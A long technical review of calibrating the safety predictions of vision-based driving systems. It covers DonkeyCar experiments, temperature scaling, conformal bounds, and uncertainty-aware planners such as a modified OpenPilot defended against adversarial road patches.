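Donkeycar is an open-source platform for turning remote-control cars into self-driving ones, aimed mainly at hobbyists and students (Donkeycar, *About Donkey®*). Researchers also use it. In *Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Viitala, Boney and colleagues (2020) had a Donkey car learn miniature tracks by trial and error in less than five minutes of driving.

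Mao and colleagues used an indoor track about 20 m around, with a tiled floor and sharp turns. One network steers the car from its camera images. A separate convolutional network, the safety predictor, takes a single 64 × 64 pixel image and outputs the probability that the car will be safe k steps later, for k from 1 to 50. At 10 to 30 images per second, 50 steps last between 1.7 and 5 seconds.

"Safe" means the car is within a fixed distance of the track's centre line. An overhead camera followed a coloured marker on the car to provide these labels, but the predictor doesn't need that camera once it is trained. The probability refers to a single moment, so a car that leaves the track at step 20 and is back by step 50 counts as safe at step 50. A single image also doesn't show the car's speed.

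The group recorded 25 normal driving sequences, averaging about 748 frames each. The car was safe in 52.5% of the frames. They used 68% of the data for training, 16% for calibration and 16% for testing, without dividing any sequence between sets. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of the test frames into the training set. After training they froze the predictor, so the later steps change only how its output is converted into a probability.

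### Expected calibration error

To measure miscalibration, Guo and colleagues sort predictions into bins by their stated probability. In each bin they compare the average stated probability, conf, with the share of predictions that came true, acc. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

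Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. These are invented predictions for 20 frames:

| Stated probability of being on the track | Frames | Actually on the track | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 (80%) | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 1 (20%) | 0.40 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 (20%) | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.175.

The ECE depends on how the frames are binned. With all 20 frames in one bin, the average stated probability is 62.5% and the car was on the track in 50% of frames, so the ECE falls to 0.125. It falls because the 10% predictions were too low and the others too high, and these errors partly cancel in a single bin. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls the need for bins a major limitation of the measure.

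A worse problem is that answering 50% on all 20 frames would give a perfect ECE of 0, because the car was on the track in half of them. Ovadia and colleagues warned of this in 2019. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which deals with language models that grade answers, treats ECE as a secondary measure for this reason. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), also reflects how informative the predictions are. Lower is better, and the score is 0.21 for the predictions in the table and 0.25 for the constant answer.

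### One temperature for every frame

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfidence after training. It divides the network's raw score by a constant T, the temperature, before converting the score into a probability. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, the raw score is ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 95% has a score of 2.94. With T = 2, the score falls to 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of 81%.

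An engineer chooses the T that makes the outcomes on a held-out set of frames most probable. Any T above 1 moves probabilities towards 50% but never past it, so the predicted label stays the same. This method works well on familiar data, even with only one adjustable number. It reduced the ECE of the 110-layer image classifier that Guo and colleagues studied from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

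A temperature that suits normal frames can be wrong when conditions change. Suppose the car turns out to be safe on 81% of normal frames with a raw prediction of 95%, so T = 2 is right. In the dark, it might be safe on only 60% of the frames with that prediction. The right temperature would then be about 7.3, but T = 2 would still give 81%, which is 21 percentage points too high. Using 7.3 all the time would make the predictor far too cautious in good light.

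*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar result in classifiers tested on satellite images with added cloud. For one model at a medium level of cloud, the ECE was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with a temperature fitted to clear images.

### Four faults

For the test, the group drove the car another 37 times, with one of four faults each time, and recorded 22,253 frames:

- darkness, made by lowering the brightness of the whole image
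- blur, as from a lens out of focus
- steering bias, made by adding random errors to the steering and throttle commands
- delay, with slow processing and periods in which the camera image froze

The paper describes these as real-world faults. The car and track were physical, but software produced the faults while the car was driving. The name "steering bias" is also a little misleading, because the paper describes the fault both as random error and as a worn steering motor that always pulls left. Unlike a constant pull, random errors partly cancel over time.

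### A temperature that rises with unfamiliarity

The correction begins with reconstruction error, the measure that Pomerleau introduced for ALVINN. An autoencoder trained on normal driving rebuilds each of the last 100 frames, and the average squared pixel error is the raw score. The group then rescales it to a score ρ between 0 and 1:

ρ = (raw error − μ) / 2σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw error on normal calibration frames. Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1.

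Suppose μ is 0.010, σ is 0.002 and each dark frame has an error of 0.020. Ten frames after the light fails, the average over the window is 0.011 and ρ is 0.25. After 40 frames, the average is 0.014 and ρ reaches 1, where it stays even if the room gets darker.

A second score, δ, is meant to catch faults in the car's motion that leave individual images looking normal. It uses a world model, made up of the autoencoder and a network that predicts how the autoencoder's internal code will change after each steering and throttle command. The group computes 12 numbers over the same 100-frame window. Three describe how much the world model's predictions vary under Monte Carlo dropout. Six describe the steering commands, such as how often they reverse direction and how long they stay constant. The last three cover steering jitter and how closely and quickly the image responds to steering. The score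 δ is the distance of these 12 numbers from their normal average, adjusted for their usual variation and correlation, and rescaled in the same way as ρ.

The next step is *test-time augmentation*. The predictor processes nine versions of the current image: the original and eight copies with random changes in contrast and colour saturation and a little added noise. Averaging the nine probabilities lowers confidence when small changes in appearance alter the answer. If the original gets 0.95 and the copies get 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.95, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.55, the average is 0.80. If all nine get 0.95, the average stays at 0.95.

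Finally, the two scores set the temperature:

T = T_k · exp(w_ρ·ρ + w_δ·δ)

T_k is an ordinary temperature for predictions k steps ahead, fitted to normal frames. The weights w_ρ and w_δ set how strongly each score raises the temperature. With T_k = 2, w_ρ = 1 and δ = 0, an average prediction of 95% becomes 81% when ρ is 0, 71% when ρ is 0.5 and 63% when ρ is 1.

Normal frames alone can't determine the two weights, because both scores are usually low on them. The group therefore added data they had corrupted with eight kinds of image damage, including fog, frost, pixelation and JPEG compression, and three changes to the driving record, such as pairing images with steering commands from a different drive. They left out brightness changes, blurring, noise in the commands and frozen frames so that these four test faults would be new to the calibrator.

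### Calibration error by fault

The table gives the ECE averaged over prediction distances from 5 to 50 steps. The last row is calculated from the share of safe frames under each fault. For example, the car was safe in 63.4% of the dark frames, so a constant answer of 50% is off by 0.134.

| Method | Darkness | Blur | Steering bias | Delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
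| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| DAC | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Nine copies | 0.253 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Nine copies and δ | 0.225 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.159 | 0.148 |
| Nine copies and ρ | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| Nine copies, ρ and δ | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |
| Always 50% | 0.134 | 0.207 | 0.024 | 0.074 | 0.110 |

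DAC, the best rival method, also varies the temperature, raising it when an image's internal features are far from those of familiar images. Averaging nine copies was enough on its own to beat DAC, which had no copies to average. But the full method scored 0.142 without the copies, so it would beat DAC without them too. The comparison did not include deep ensembles, which Roschewitz and colleagues found to be among the most effective ways to keep classifiers calibrated under shift.

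The constant answer beats the full method on every fault except blur. The calculation is approximate, because the shares refer to all recorded frames rather than the frames exactly k steps ahead. A higher temperature moves every prediction towards 50%, and in these drives the car was safe between 43% and 71% of the time, so an answer near 50% was never badly off on average. Some of the fall from 0.184 to 0.116 may therefore come from making the predictions less informative. A Brier score would show how much, but Mao and colleagues don't report one.

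On normal test frames, the full method had an ECE of 0.121, slightly worse than its average under the faults. Mao and colleagues write that it preserves performance on normal data, but they give no figure for any other method on those frames. A loss of calibration on normal frames would not be surprising, since Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often comes with worse calibration on familiar images.

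The differences between methods are statistically significant by the group's own test, except between the last two versions of their method. The test compares five random splits of the calibration data, each evaluated on the same 37 drives with the same frozen predictor, so it shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of calibration frames. Whether the ranking would hold elsewhere remains unknown, because the experiments used a single track and only five drives for the delay fault.

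### Looking further ahead

Calibration is only part of the problem, because the predictor also became worse at telling safe moments from unsafe ones. This table gives its AUROC before any correction:

| Condition | 5 steps | 15 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.986 | 0.966 | 0.898 | 0.897 |
| Darkness | 0.834 | 0.797 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
| Blur | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.712 | 0.682 |
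| Steering bias | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.723 | 0.710 |
| Delay | 0.871 | 0.822 | 0.689 | 0.705 |

In the dark, predictions 50 steps ahead were hardly better than guesses. Rescaling with a single temperature cannot fix this, because it doesn't change how the frames are ranked by predicted probability. Such a predictor is most accurate when it gives nearly every frame the same probability, close to the overall share of safe frames.

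Mao and colleagues report that their method had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared at every distance, including the longest. That fits the table, since strong doubt is most appropriate where the predictor has the least information. But a well-calibrated 60% on every dark frame is of little use to the controller, which can't use it to decide which frames to treat differently.

### Why steering faults showed up in the images

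Used alone, ρ separated faulty drives from normal ones about as well when the fault was in the steering (AUROC 0.813) or the timing (0.809) as when it was blur (0.798), and adding δ left the average ECE at 0.116. The group had expected reconstruction error to miss steering faults, because a frame from a car with noisy steering is an ordinary picture of the track, which an autoencoder should rebuild well.

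Their explanation is that the network steers by what the camera sees, so a fault in either the steering or the camera view soon affects the other. Bad steering takes the car to unusual positions, where the view is unfamiliar. The same feedback makes small steering errors compound in closed-loop tests.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. One is that δ was a poor score. Its AUROC was only 0.669 for steering bias and 0.558 for delay, the two faults it was designed to detect, and a better measure of the car's motion might have helped. Combining δ with ρ did improve detection slightly, raising the AUROC for steering bias from 0.813 to 0.843.

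The car was already unsafe in 47.5% of the normal frames, so views from far off the centre line were common in the data. Steering bias raised that share only to 52.4%, and delay to 57.4%. Either the faults took the car to more extreme positions than before, or something else about those drives made the images harder to rebuild. Plotting reconstruction error against the car's distance from the centre line, which the overhead camera recorded, would help to settle this.

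The experiment also does not show how quickly a steering fault can be detected from the images. The window of 100 frames lasts 3 to 10 seconds at ordinary camera rates, and ρ rises gradually as faulty frames fill it. A slow warning may be good enough on a 20 m indoor track, but on a highway, a car with a steering fault could be in the next lane before the warning comes.

If δ isn't needed, the system can run much faster. The full system took 525 ms to process one frame from scratch, mostly because of the world model's predictions. Reconstruction and the nine copies together took about 67 ms and gave the same average ECE. In continuous use, the full system would also average less than 525 ms per frame, since it could update the anomaly scores only about every ten frames.

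### Whether synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones

The method fits its weights to artificial damage and then uses them on faults that were not in the fitting data. Mao and colleagues state that this requires scores that never fall as damage becomes more severe. It also requires that two frames with the same raw probability and the same scores be about equally likely to be safe, whatever caused the damage. For example, if the car is safe on 70% of foggy frames with a raw probability of 95% and a ρ of 0.8, it should be safe on roughly 70% of dark frames with the same values.

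The results partly support this, because one pair of weights improved calibration under all four faults. But the remaining error in the dark was more than twice that under steering bias, so the same score probably meant a different risk under each fault. The cap on ρ may be partly responsible, because dim light and near-total darkness can both give ρ = 1 and therefore the same temperature.

The test faults were also less novel than they sound. Pixelation, which was in the calibration data, removes fine detail much as blur does. More importantly, software generated both the calibration damage and the test faults, so the experiment shows that the weights transfer from some synthetic corruptions to others. A real dark room differs from these simulations because the camera lengthens its exposure, moving objects smear, the sensor adds noise, and any lamp produces glare.

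Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two kinds of damage on street scenes. They took networks that label every pixel as road, car and so on, and checked whether those that coped well with synthetic damage also coped well with real bad weather and darkness. Averaged over all types of damage, the correlation was 0.759. For individual types it varied a great deal:

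| Synthetic damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost was a better guide to real fog than synthetic fog was, so visual resemblance is not what makes a good stand-in. Changing the brightness was the worst stand-in of the four, and Mao and colleagues used it to produce darkness. These correlations compare networks with each other and don't measure calibration, but they are a reason to repeat the DonkeyCar test with the lights off.

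### Conformal calibration: a bound on the error

In an earlier study, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) attached a statistical guarantee to this kind of probability. They tested it on two simulated tasks and on a Donkey car on a two-lane track, where "safe" meant staying in the right-hand lane. Labelling more than 10,000 images for the car took people five to ten hours.

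They first apply whichever ordinary calibration method gives the lowest ECE. Then they use *conformal prediction*, which turns errors recorded in the past into a limit on the next one:

1. Sort a set of validation frames by predicted probability and divide them into bins with equal numbers of frames.
2. Draw a random sample of frames from one bin, with replacement, and compute the gap between the average prediction and the share of frames that were actually safe.
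3. Repeat this many times and sort the gaps by size.
4. For 95% confidence, take the gap that about 95% of the others don't exceed. This is the bin's error bound, c.

With 99 samples, c is the 95th smallest gap. If c is 0.06 and the average prediction in the bin is 80%, the reported interval runs from 74% to 86%.

The guarantee holds because a new gap from the same source as the 99 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ordered by size, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This requires the new data to come from the same source, but it requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the errors. In the invented example of the dark room, predictions of 81% were 21 points too high, and a bound of 0.06 from well-lit drives would not apply to them.

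Even under familiar conditions, the guarantee applies only to the average over a bin, not to single frames. Strictly, it also covers only further samples from the stored bin. Suppose the bin has 100 frames, 80 of them safe. Nearly all random samples of 10,000 frames from that bin would have a safe share within one point of 80%, so the bound would be tight and would hold for the stored bin. But the true share on future drives could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so the bound could be wrong about the next drive.

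On test data for the Donkey car, the bounds contained the actual error 98.5% of the time, with an average bound of 0.063. This is less reassuring because Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin split their data at random. They state that every example comes from an independent drive, but that is hard to reconcile with thousands of images from one small car. If neighbouring frames ended up on both sides of the split, the test frames resembled the calibration frames far more than frames from a new drive would. The 2026 experiment avoided this by keeping whole sequences together.

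### Adapting the network to each image

Some of the predictors in the 2025 study forecast future camera images and pass them to a second network, the evaluator, which classifies the car as in or out of its lane. The forecast images are blurry and distorted, so they differ from the images the evaluator was trained on (a distribution shift) even when the road is ordinary.

To deal with this, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin adjust the evaluator slightly for every image, using a method called MEMO that needs no labels. They make several altered copies of the image and average the evaluator's answers. They then change the evaluator's weights by one small step to lower the entropy of this average, which makes the answers more consistent and more confident. For example, moving the average from 70% safe and 30% unsafe to 80% and 20% lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.50.

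On 500 strongly shifted Donkey car images, this cut the share of unsafe cases that the evaluator judged safe from 18% to 9%. On normal images, the share rose from 2.7% to 3.2%. In a simulated racing game, the share fell much further, from 53% to 7%.

The altered copies are an odd choice for lane following because some are rotated, sheared or shifted, as well as changed in colour. Like the random cropping that Teti and colleagues used, this trains the network to ignore small shifts of the lane line. The nine copies in the 2026 method differ only in contrast, saturation and noise, so the lane stays in the same place.

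MEMO also raises confidence, whereas the 2026 correction lowers it on unfamiliar images. If the evaluator already favours the wrong answer, MEMO increases its confidence in that answer. The tests of MEMO measured accuracy but not calibration.

MEMO is not meant for tracks or manoeuvres missing from the training data. For those, the study relies on the conformal intervals becoming wider. But the algorithm computes one bound per bin in advance, so an unfamiliar scene gets a wider interval only if the network's prediction falls in a bin with a larger bound. An overconfident prediction of 95% would get the same bound as ordinary frames with predictions near 95%.

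### A calibrated probability and a safe car

These are the 2025 results for the simplest predictor of the Donkey car, a convolutional network that goes directly from images to a safety prediction:

| Steps ahead | ECE before calibration | ECE after | Brier score after | Unsafe cases predicted safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.108 | 26% |
| 60 | 0.181 | 0.061 | 0.129 | 37% |
| 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 43% |

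At 90 steps, calibration cut the ECE by almost three quarters, and the network's probabilities then matched the observed frequencies fairly well. They were still not very informative about which cases would be unsafe. The Brier score was not far below the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give, and the network predicted "safe" in 43% of the cases that turned out unsafe.

Other rows of the same results should be read with caution. A Brier score can't be smaller than the square of the ECE for the same predictions. But for one predictor with a memory, the study lists a Brier score of 0.004 at 30 steps and an ECE of 0.129, which squares to 0.017, so at least one of the two listed figures must be wrong.

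Calibration also does not change how the car drives. In the 2026 experiment, a perfectly calibrated predictor would have given the normal drives an average probability of 52.5%, because the car was outside the safe distance nearly half the time. Conversely, a car that never left the track would have an ECE of 0.4 if its predictor always output 60%. The car was safe in 63.4% of the dark frames, more often than in the normal drives, but the full method's ECE was higher in the dark (0.165) than on normal test frames (0.121).

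Better probabilities can make a car safer only if something acts on them, for example by slowing the car down. Mao and colleagues left that for future work, so the corrected confidence had no effect on the car in their tests. Whether it could help depends on the threshold at which a controller acts. In the worked example, a raw prediction of 95% became 81% on a normal frame and 63% on a very unfamiliar one. A controller that brakes below 50% would not brake on either frame, with or without the temperature correction. One that slows down below 70% would slow down on the unfamiliar frame, but not if it used the raw prediction or a single fixed temperature.

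## Using uncertainty to steer, slow down or stop: five systems

The five systems below act on their uncertainty by choosing a different path or reducing speed, which the DonkeyCar experiments did not do. Three drove better in closed-loop simulation as a result. A fourth ran on a real race car, but its developers did not measure whether the car became safer. Researchers tested the fifth only on recorded scenes that did not respond to the car. None of the tests measured how often a system would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary road.

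### A road patch that misleads lane centring

OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software that keeps a car centred in its lane. Security researchers had shown that a patch on the road that looks like ordinary dirt to a driver can distort the lane that OpenPilot's network detects and cause the car to leave its lane within a second. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) modified OpenPilot to resist this attack.

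OpenPilot's network outputs the left and right lane lines, a confidence for each line, and a predicted path for the car. The planner takes a weighted average of the lines and the path, giving the path more weight when confidence in the lines is low. This weighting did harm under attack. Liang, Jiao and colleagues found in *WIP*, an earlier work-in-progress paper, that confidence in both lines fell sharply before the car reached the patch or began to drift. The planner therefore gave more weight to the predicted path, which bent towards the opposite lane.

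For example, suppose the midpoint between the detected lines is 0.2 m too far left and the predicted path is 1.2 m too far left. Jiao and colleagues combine the two lines' confidences l and r as l + r − l·r, which gives 0.99 if both are 0.9 and 0.51 if both are 0.3. If the planner weights the midpoint by this number and the predicted path by the remainder, the planned path is 0.21 m off at high confidence and 0.69 m off at low confidence. The low confidence correctly indicated that the detected lines were less reliable, but it gave no evidence that the predicted path was accurate.

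When the combined confidence falls below a threshold, the modified system activates a second network that estimates the uncertainty of 192 points on the lane lines. For each point, this network outputs a variance for the aleatoric uncertainty and uses 20 runs of Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the epistemic uncertainty. The system adds the two variances, so standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.4 m combine to 0.5 m. The two kinds of uncertainty were usually similar in size, and both grew with distance from the car.

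The planner then moves each line inward by one standard deviation. The space between the lines narrows with distance, and the lines usually cross somewhere ahead. The planner averages the two shifted lines, giving more weight to the more certain one, and mixes the result with OpenPilot's original path, which gets less weight as confidence falls.

Unequal weights move the average away from the centre of the lane. Suppose the lines are 1.8 m to either side of the car, with a standard deviation of 0.6 m on the left and 0.2 m on the right. The narrowed lines are then 1.2 m to the left and 1.6 m to the right. Their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the average is 0.9 m to the right of the centre. This shift may help against a patch that pulls the car to the left. But if shade hides the left line on an ordinary road, the same formula pulls the car towards the right-hand line.

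A model predictive controller steers by repeatedly computing the best sequence of commands for the near future, applying the first one and then recalculating. Jiao and colleagues added a penalty for coming close to the narrowed lines. The system also brakes hard while confidence is below the threshold, and it plans from the most confident of the last seven frames. Those frames cover 0.35 seconds, or 7 m at the test speed of 20 m/s. One of the patches was 96 m long, so earlier frames can help only at its beginning.

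On a highway, a car leaves its lane after moving about 0.74 m sideways. In closed-loop simulation, the patches moved the car 0.8 to 1.2 m with the original OpenPilot and 0.1 to 0.4 m with the modified version, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch. In another test, the group used recorded highway images adjusted to the car's simulated position, and the modified version reduced a deviation of more than 1.5 m by about 67%. The car's speed was fixed in that test, so the improvement came from steering rather than braking.

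Jiao and colleagues report that the modified system stayed centred on a straight highway when no patch was present, but they give no rate of unnecessary braking. They did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and looks for a patch that leaves confidence high. They expected the method to extend to other attacks but tested only this one, so their results do not show whether it would work against later attacks or in newer versions of OpenPilot.

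### Planning for several possible roads

OpenPilot's planner follows a single path, even in the modified version, which adjusts that path for uncertainty. In *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision*, Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger (2025) instead have the controller plan for several possible roads at once. They tested this with a simulated miniature car on a track 50 cm wide.

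The car's camera also measures depth, and the system uses its images to estimate the curvature of the road's centreline up to 3.5 m ahead. To generate other possible centrelines, it randomly changes the numbers that describe the curvature and redraws the line. It keeps a line only if every part of it is within 10 cm of the estimate. Trisovic and colleagues chose this limit because the largest error in their earlier runs was just under 9 cm.

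They limit the error in position because even a small error in curvature causes a position error that grows with distance. On a nearly straight road, a constant curvature error κ moves the centreline sideways by about ½κs² after s metres. At 3.5 m, the system would keep a line with a curvature error of 0.01 per metre, which moves it 6 cm, but discard one with an error of 0.02 per metre, which moves it 12 cm.

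After 100 attempts, the system passes the estimated centreline and the four or nine accepted lines farthest from it to the controller. The controller must find one sequence of commands that keeps the car on the road whichever line is correct. Suppose that, at some point ahead, one sampled centreline is 8 cm to the left of the estimate and another is 9 cm to the right. The road extends 25 cm to either side of its centreline. To stay on the road in all three cases, the car must keep between 16 cm left and 17 cm right of the estimated centre, which reduces the usable width from 50 cm to 33 cm.

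These are the car's distances from the true centreline over ten runs with each number of lines:

| Centrelines | Mean distance | Largest distance per lap, average | Largest distance in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.37 cm | 17.71 cm | 22.61 cm |
| 5 | 3.48 cm | 16.02 cm | 21.08 cm |
| 10 | 3.41 cm | 14.07 cm | 17.57 cm |

Going from five lines to ten hardly changed the mean distance but reduced the largest by 3.5 cm. The centreline estimates were about equally accurate in all three cases, so the improvement came from the controller. The car's centre of gravity stayed within the 25 cm limit even with a single line, so the table shows a larger safety margin but not fewer departures from the road. However, the wheels came closer to the edge than these distances suggest.

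More caution did not always help. On a second track with five centrelines, the largest distance was 18.95 cm with the 10 cm limit but 22.36 cm with a 20 cm limit. Trisovic and colleagues suggest that very unlikely roads make it harder for the controller to find a good plan in difficult places. The 10 cm limit reduced the average speed only slightly, from 1.49 to 1.47 m/s.

The simulation was favourable because the car's position was known exactly, the road was flat, and the centreline was clearly visible. The group also tested the road estimator, but not the controller, on images from a physical car on a track 1 m wide. The estimator's worst error there was 29 cm, more than half the distance from the centreline to the edge.

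The method has no formal guarantee, and its 10 cm limit is fixed while the car drives. On an unfamiliar surface, the estimate may be much worse, but the sampled lines do not spread out. Trisovic and colleagues propose adjusting the limit according to how well the fitted centreline matches the camera's measurements. This would detect scattered measurements, but not measurements that form a clean line in the wrong place.

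### A race car that slows down when uncertain

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) used uncertainty to control only a car's speed, as Pomerleau had done with ALVINN. Their car races on tracks marked with traffic cones. One part of its software maps the cones and plans the steering. A separate network classifies the road ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard bend to the left or right, which makes seven classes.

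An ordinary classifier divides its probability among individual classes. A random-set network can also assign belief to a set of classes without dividing it among them. For example, it might give 0.5 to "medium left", 0.4 to the set "medium or hard left", and 0.1 to the set of all seven classes. The 0.4 means the image supports a fairly tight left bend but does not show how tight.

The controller needs a single number, so the system first converts these beliefs into ordinary probabilities by dividing each set's belief equally among its members. In the example, "medium left" gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.014, or about 0.71, "hard left" gets about 0.21, and each of the other five classes gets 0.014. The entropy of these probabilities is about 1.26 bits. The maximum for seven classes, reached when all are equally likely, is 2.81 bits. The car reduces its speed as entropy rises:

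| Entropy in bits | Share of the requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% (full stop) |

These thresholds allow a lot of uncertainty. If the network splits its probability evenly between a hard left and a hard right, the entropy is only 1 bit, so the car continues at full speed. Even four equally likely classes give only 2 bits. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across classes, but not how much those classes differ. In the tests, the average entropy was 2.31 bits when the network mistook a hard right bend for an easy left one. At that value, the car would still drive at 80% of the requested speed.

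The group trained and tested three kinds of network on 919 images:

| Network | Accuracy, seven classes | Accuracy, left, right or straight |
|---|---|---|
| Random-set | 75.5% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary convolutional | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Bayesian | 56.5% | 82.6% |

The test set had only 184 images, so the random-set network's lead over the ordinary one in the seven-class test was just 14 images. If the two results came from separate samples of that size, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The Bayesian network's poor result may also reflect the small training set, since it did slightly better than the ordinary network when it had only three classes to learn.

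Manchingal and colleagues claim superior calibration but report no calibration error. Their evidence is that the random-set network's entropy was clearly higher on 268 confusing images, with fallen or randomly placed cones, than on normal ones, and that the other two networks separated the two groups less well. This result supports using entropy as a warning but is not evidence of calibration.

On the track, the car slowed down as intended. With random and fallen cones, it slowed for long periods and often almost stopped. It also almost stopped several times on a normal lap, in the tighter or more ambiguous sections. Manchingal and colleagues describe these slowdowns as safer driving, but they don't give lap times or the number of crashes or track departures, with or without the speed control, so the near-stops on the normal lap could be sensible caution or false alarms.

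### Uncertain ground and the neighbouring lane

A planner can also use uncertainty to choose between paths. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-only system that does this. It maps the ground around the car and estimates the probability that each small square is drivable. For each square, the network outputs a raw score for every type of surface and a standard deviation for each score. The system samples the scores many times, applies softmax to each sample and averages the results. With only two types of surface, a score difference of 2 in favour of "road" gives a probability of 0.88. If that difference has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability falls to about 0.72.

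The system then converts the drivable probability p into a safety score:

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

H is the entropy of "drivable or not" in bits, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For p = 0.9, H is 0.47 and S is 0.71. For p = 0.6, H is 0.97 and S is 0.50. Each candidate path gets the lowest score of any square it crosses, and a low score makes the planner less likely to choose that path. The system rejects any path that crosses a square it has classified as not drivable.

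The score S always rises with p, so it ranks the paths in the same order as p. The entropy term only changes the size of the differences between scores. The information about uncertainty comes from the sampling, which lowers p where the surface scores are doubtful.

Avoiding uncertain ground can take a car out of its lane. If a deep shadow lies across the car's lane, p might fall to 0.6 there, while a path that swings into the neighbouring lane might cross only squares with p of at least 0.9, since that lane is also drivable. Staying in the lane scores 0.50 and leaving it scores 0.71, so the map favours leaving. Ryu and colleagues therefore added a lane-following term during training. It penalises the planned path for its distance from the centreline wherever the human driver followed the centre of the lane, but does not apply during the driver's lane changes and turns.

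They tested different versions on difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. The overall score combines collisions, staying on the road, lane keeping, progress and other measures.

| Version | Overall score | Staying on drivable ground | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drivability map | 59.7 | 73.4 | 94.1 |
| Map without uncertainty | 66.6 | not reported | 95.0 |
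| Map without uncertainty, lane term | 67.8 | not reported | 95.9 |
| Map with uncertainty | 69.2 | 84.6 | not reported |
| Map with uncertainty, lane term | 69.7 | 83.8 | 96.1 |

Most of the gain came from the map, which added 6.9 points. Uncertainty added another 2.6, and the lane term added 0.6. Ryu and colleagues do not report lane keeping for the version with uncertainty but no lane term, so it is unclear whether avoiding uncertain ground made the planner leave its lane. The full system scored higher than DiffusionDrive, which uses the same kind of planner with cameras and lidar and scored 66.2. Human drivers scored 89.7.

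NAVSIM's recorded scenes don't respond to the car's plan, so the results don't show whether SUPER-AD would drive better in closed loop. The system estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, so an unfamiliar road surface might not lower p.

### Acting on the riskiest plausible position

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, correct the measurements that pass between the vision networks and the controller, without changing either. Their simulated car follows a lane behind another vehicle in CARLA. One network detects the vehicle ahead and another detects the lane. The system uses their outputs to calculate the car's distance to that vehicle, its distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane.

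A small Bayesian network then estimates which true positions could have produced these measurements. Miao and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 pairs of measured and true values, collected in 20 kinds of weather. At each step, the system draws several possible positions from this network and picks the riskiest one from which the car can still stay safe, and the controller treats that position as the true one. If the camera puts the vehicle ahead at 20 m but the true distance could be from 14 to 24 m, the car brakes as it would at 14 m.

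Miao and colleagues prove that the car always stays safe under three conditions:

- With perfect measurements, the controller would keep the car safe.
- The true position is always among the positions considered plausible.
- Any command that is safe in a riskier position is also safe in a less risky one.

The car finished all 54 test scenarios safely when it received exact measurements from the simulator, which supports the assumption about the controller. But the plausible positions included the true one on only 91.2% of test data. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the plausible positions would include the true one for ten frames in a row only about 40% of the time. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee safety for the system as built.

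The assumption about risk is reasonable for following distance, because braking hard enough for a gap of 14 m is also safe at 20 m. It is less convincing for lane position. Suppose the car could be 0.6 m left of the centre or 0.5 m right of it. The left position is riskier, so the controller steers right. If the car is really on the right, this moves it closer to the edge. The method works best when all the plausible positions are on the same side of the centre.

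The scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. Without the correction, the car finished safely only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. In the other 45, all with fog and rain, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. With the correction, it finished safely in 33 of those 45 (73%). Miao and colleagues don't separate collisions from lane departures, so it's unclear how much of the improvement was in lane following.

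They attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases in which the true position was not among the plausible ones. The choice of controller also seems to have mattered:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios made safe |
|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which steers towards a point ahead | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley, which uses the car's angle and distance from the centre | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified geometric controller | 15 of 15 |

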